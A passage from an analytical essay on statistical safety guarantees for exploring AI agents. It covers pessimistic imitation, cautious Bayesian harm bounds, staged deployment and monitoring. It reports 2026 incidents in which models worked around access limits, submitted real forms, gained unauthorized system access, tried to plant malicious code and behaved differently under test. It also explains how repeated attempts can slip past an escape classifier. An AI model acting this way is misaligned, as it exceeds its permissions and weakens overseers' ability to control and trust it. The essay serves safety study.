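A more cautious imitator would avoid actions that the demonstrator might never take. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed one. It needs no assumption that situations repeat or resemble each other. Instead, it assumes that the demonstrator's true policy is on a countable list of candidates and has a positive prior weight w. At each step, the imitator does the following:

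1. Rank the candidate policies by their current weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives it.
3. Use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two candidates remain. One reads a file 70% of the time and edits it 30% of the time. The other reads it 50% of the time, edits it 40% and deletes it 10%. The imitator then reads the file 50% of the time, edits it 30%, never deletes it on its own initiative, and asks for help the remaining 20%.

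With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy always stays among the remaining candidates. The imitator then never gives any action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues use this to fix the KL limit, because a policy within b nats of this imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. An action the demonstrator would never take keeps a probability of zero.

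The price is the number of questions. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and there are A possible actions, then

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ A·α⁻³·(24/w + 12).

The sum is finite, so questions become rarer over time. But with two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the confidence is 99% and the right-hand side is about 5 × 10¹⁹. The bound then permits about 5 × 10²² steps at which the imitator has at least a 10% chance of asking a question.

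The bound on rare events is just as loose. It ensures that an event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator, but with the same numbers it is informative only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about 10^(−1,500,000). If that probability is zero, the bound on the imitator's probability is also zero.

Results in practice can be much better than these bounds. In a toy example with about half a million candidate policies, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients. Over 20 runs, it asked roughly 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. However, the candidates included the true policy by design.

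Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider it a main weakness that the demonstrator's true policy must be on the list, and that α must be set well below that policy's weight, which nobody knows. A list of all computer programs excludes very little, but a policy that takes a megabyte to describe would start with a weight of about 2^(−8,000,000). Watching the demonstrator usually raises this weight, but not relative to policies that differ only in situations that haven't come up yet. In those situations, the imitator has to ask the demonstrator.

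Nobody has found a practical way to compute the full method. An obvious substitute is to train several networks and take the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same data may well all make the same mistake in a new situation.

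### Bounding harm with a cautious theory

Positive prior weight can also support a bound on harm in one particular context. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a countable list of theories about the world, each of which predicts the probability of harm from an action. The table shows three theories and one proposed action:

| Theory | Weight after seeing the data | Predicted harm | Product |
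|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| B | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The weighted average is 5.4%, so a system with a 10% limit would approve the action. The cautious method picks theory C, which has the largest product, and uses its prediction of 50%, so it would reject the action.

Bengio and colleagues proved that, if observations are independent and come from one distribution, this prediction is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight, so another theory can have a larger product of weight and predicted harm only if it predicts more harm.

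Before that point, the bound can fail. If A had a weight of 99.9% and C had 0.1%, the method would pick A and approve the action at a supposed risk of 0.1%, even if C were true. The theorem guarantees that such errors end after a finite number of observations, but it does not give that number.

The result also requires any two theories on the list to predict different data. An exploring agent has trouble with theories that predict the same observations in every familiar situation but disagree about a new one. Data from familiar situations cannot distinguish these theories, so the choice between them depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues also give bounds for data that are not independent. These bounds hold with a stated probability, become looser as that probability rises, and also require the true theory to have positive prior weight.

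### What agents did in 2026

Recent incidents show how agents end up outside the conditions their developers planned for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a software flaw, submitted real forms, or worked around limits on data access. Anthropic, which develops Claude, judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that when the model could not finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

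Persistence of this kind is a selection rule because it affects which situations an agent enters. When an agent keeps trying alternatives at an obstacle instead of stopping, it moves from situations its designers have seen towards ones they have not.

Sometimes designers are wrong from the start about the situation an agent will enter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Under the test plan, real targets had probability zero, so no density ratio calculated from that plan would have included them.

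These reports don't give a harm rate. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as the four. Four in 481 million, or one in 120 million, isn't a reliable harm rate because the scan deliberately included many kinds of transcripts, its first stage passed on only 9.2 million for closer review, and it could have missed cases.

An average can hide a high rate in one context. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes another incident, in which a model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Anthropic reran the model from one point in the transcript, and it started the attack in 83% of the runs. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of theirs. Such reruns estimate how likely an action is in one context, but not how often that context arises. The developers had also switched off the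 safeguards that come with released models.

A long record of tests without incidents is weak evidence of safety in real use if agents behave differently when they recognize a test. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic has observed this in some scenarios. Three thousand tests without harm would normally show, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below 0.1%. If the agent can tell tests from real use, tests and real use are not exchangeable, and this bound applies only to tests.

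*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers wrote it for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and worked only from Anthropic's own report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

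Limited capability is a reasonable ground for believing that the risk from today's agents is low, but not for expecting the same of stronger ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

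### Four assumptions for an exploring agent

Physical laws can justify assuming smoothness for some machines. If a robot arm has an effective mass of 5 kg and a top speed of 2 m/s, moving 0.1 m/s faster adds at most 1 joule to an impact. No comparable law covers software. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model submitted a real government form after its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. The two forms may look the same on the screen, but submitting them has entirely different consequences. A distance measure that separated them would have to account for whether the site is real, and the agent got that wrong.

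Bounded ratios have the best justification of the four assumptions, because an engineer can enforce a cap on action probabilities. Their weak point is the base policy's harm rate, which may be much higher in new situations than overall. Suppose an imitation of human behaviour causes harm in one episode in a million, and a new kind of situation arises in one episode in a thousand. If all the harm occurs in that situation, the harm rate there is one in a thousand. An agent that always works in such situations, with its probability ratio over whole episodes capped at 10, could then have a harm rate of up to 1%, rather than the 0.001% calculated from the overall rate. If the situation has never arisen before, the imitation's harm rate there is unknown, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives a reason not to substitute the demonstrator's rate.

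A finite space is easy to justify when an engineer builds it, for instance by giving an agent a menu of 20 tools. But the menu doesn't make the set of situations in which the agent uses those tools finite. A tool for submitting forms, for example, works on every kind of site. One could add a category for "anything new" and calibrate it on past surprises, but this assumes that future surprises resemble past ones.

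If cases are exchangeable, past data can be used to estimate how common surprises are. The chance that the next case belongs to a new category is about equal to the share of past cases that are the only ones in their category. With 50 such cases among 10,000, that chance is about 0.5%. It will be higher for an agent that prefers unexplored options, possibly close to 100%.

Developers have the code for an agent's selection rule and can record its random numbers, but exploration makes the rule hard to replay. When an agent tries several routes to a goal, its next choice depends on how websites and other programs responded to its previous choice. Replaying the choice on swapped data would require knowing how those systems would have responded to requests the agent never sent. A simulator could supply the responses, but the guarantee would then depend on the simulator.

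### Expanding in stages, abstaining and restricting actions

One constructive reply is to expand an agent's exploration in small steps and measure the results after each one. Suppose each new policy may make any episode at most twice as likely as the previous policy did, and the permitted harm rate is 0.1%. The current policy must then show a harm rate below 0.05% before each expansion.

The total error probability of these tests is at most 5%, however many stages there are, if stage k uses an error probability of 0.05/(k(k+1)). The first stage then requires about 7,400 episodes without harm and the twentieth about 18,100, provided the environment stays the same.

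This is acceptable for a shopping assistant. But a policy at the permitted harm rate would cause about seven accidents in 7,400 episodes, so the procedure detects danger by allowing accidents to happen. It also doesn't test episodes that the current policy can't produce.

An agent can instead abstain, as the pessimistic imitator does when it asks for help. This works if waiting is harmless and the person who answers knows what is safe, but neither is certain in a new situation. An operator who has never seen a kind of system before may approve a harmful command, and an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day and asks for help with 2% of them produces 200 questions a day. An agent that tends to work around obstacles may also try to work around a refusal, so software that the agent can't change has to enforce the rule.

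Restricting what the agent can do makes many of these estimates unnecessary. An agent without a network connection can't submit a form to a real website, whatever its policy or the distribution of its tasks. The four incidents with misconfigured tests show that it is also an assumption that such a restriction is in place, but engineers can check this before the agent starts, without harming anyone. After its later findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. However, an agent without internet access can't do work that needs it, and tests of such an agent provide less evidence about agents that have access.

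### How late an alarm comes

Developers can also let an agent act and watch for signs that conditions have changed. Suppose its harm rate is normally 0.1% and rises to 1%. A standard test calculates how many times more likely each observation is at the 1% rate than at the 0.1% rate, multiplies these ratios together, and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. This keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%.

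Each accident multiplies the product by 10, and each harmless case multiplies it by 0.991, so one accident is never enough to raise the alarm. On average, the alarm takes more than 200 cases and at least two accidents after the change. A more sensitive test could react to the first accident, though it would also raise more false alarms. No test based on accidents can react before the first one.

These figures assume that somebody notices each accident immediately. In July 2026, a Claude model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later. The police had marked the tip as spam, so the delay did little damage. In the cybersecurity cases, Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed an incident from January, and the company didn't find it until August. If an agent had copied itself or destroyed records, the harm could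 have become irreversible during such a delay.

If one error is catastrophic, monitoring has to catch it before the action takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Such a classifier needs a low miss rate on the actions the agent actually attempts. If it catches all of 3,000 known escape attempts, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate on similar attempts is below 0.1%. But an agent that keeps trying until something works selects for attempts the classifier misses. If each new attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past the classifier, and a blocked attempt does not end the task, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts gets past. Ending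 the task at the first alarm reduces that chance to 0.1% per task, but only for attempts that resemble the 3,000 in the test.
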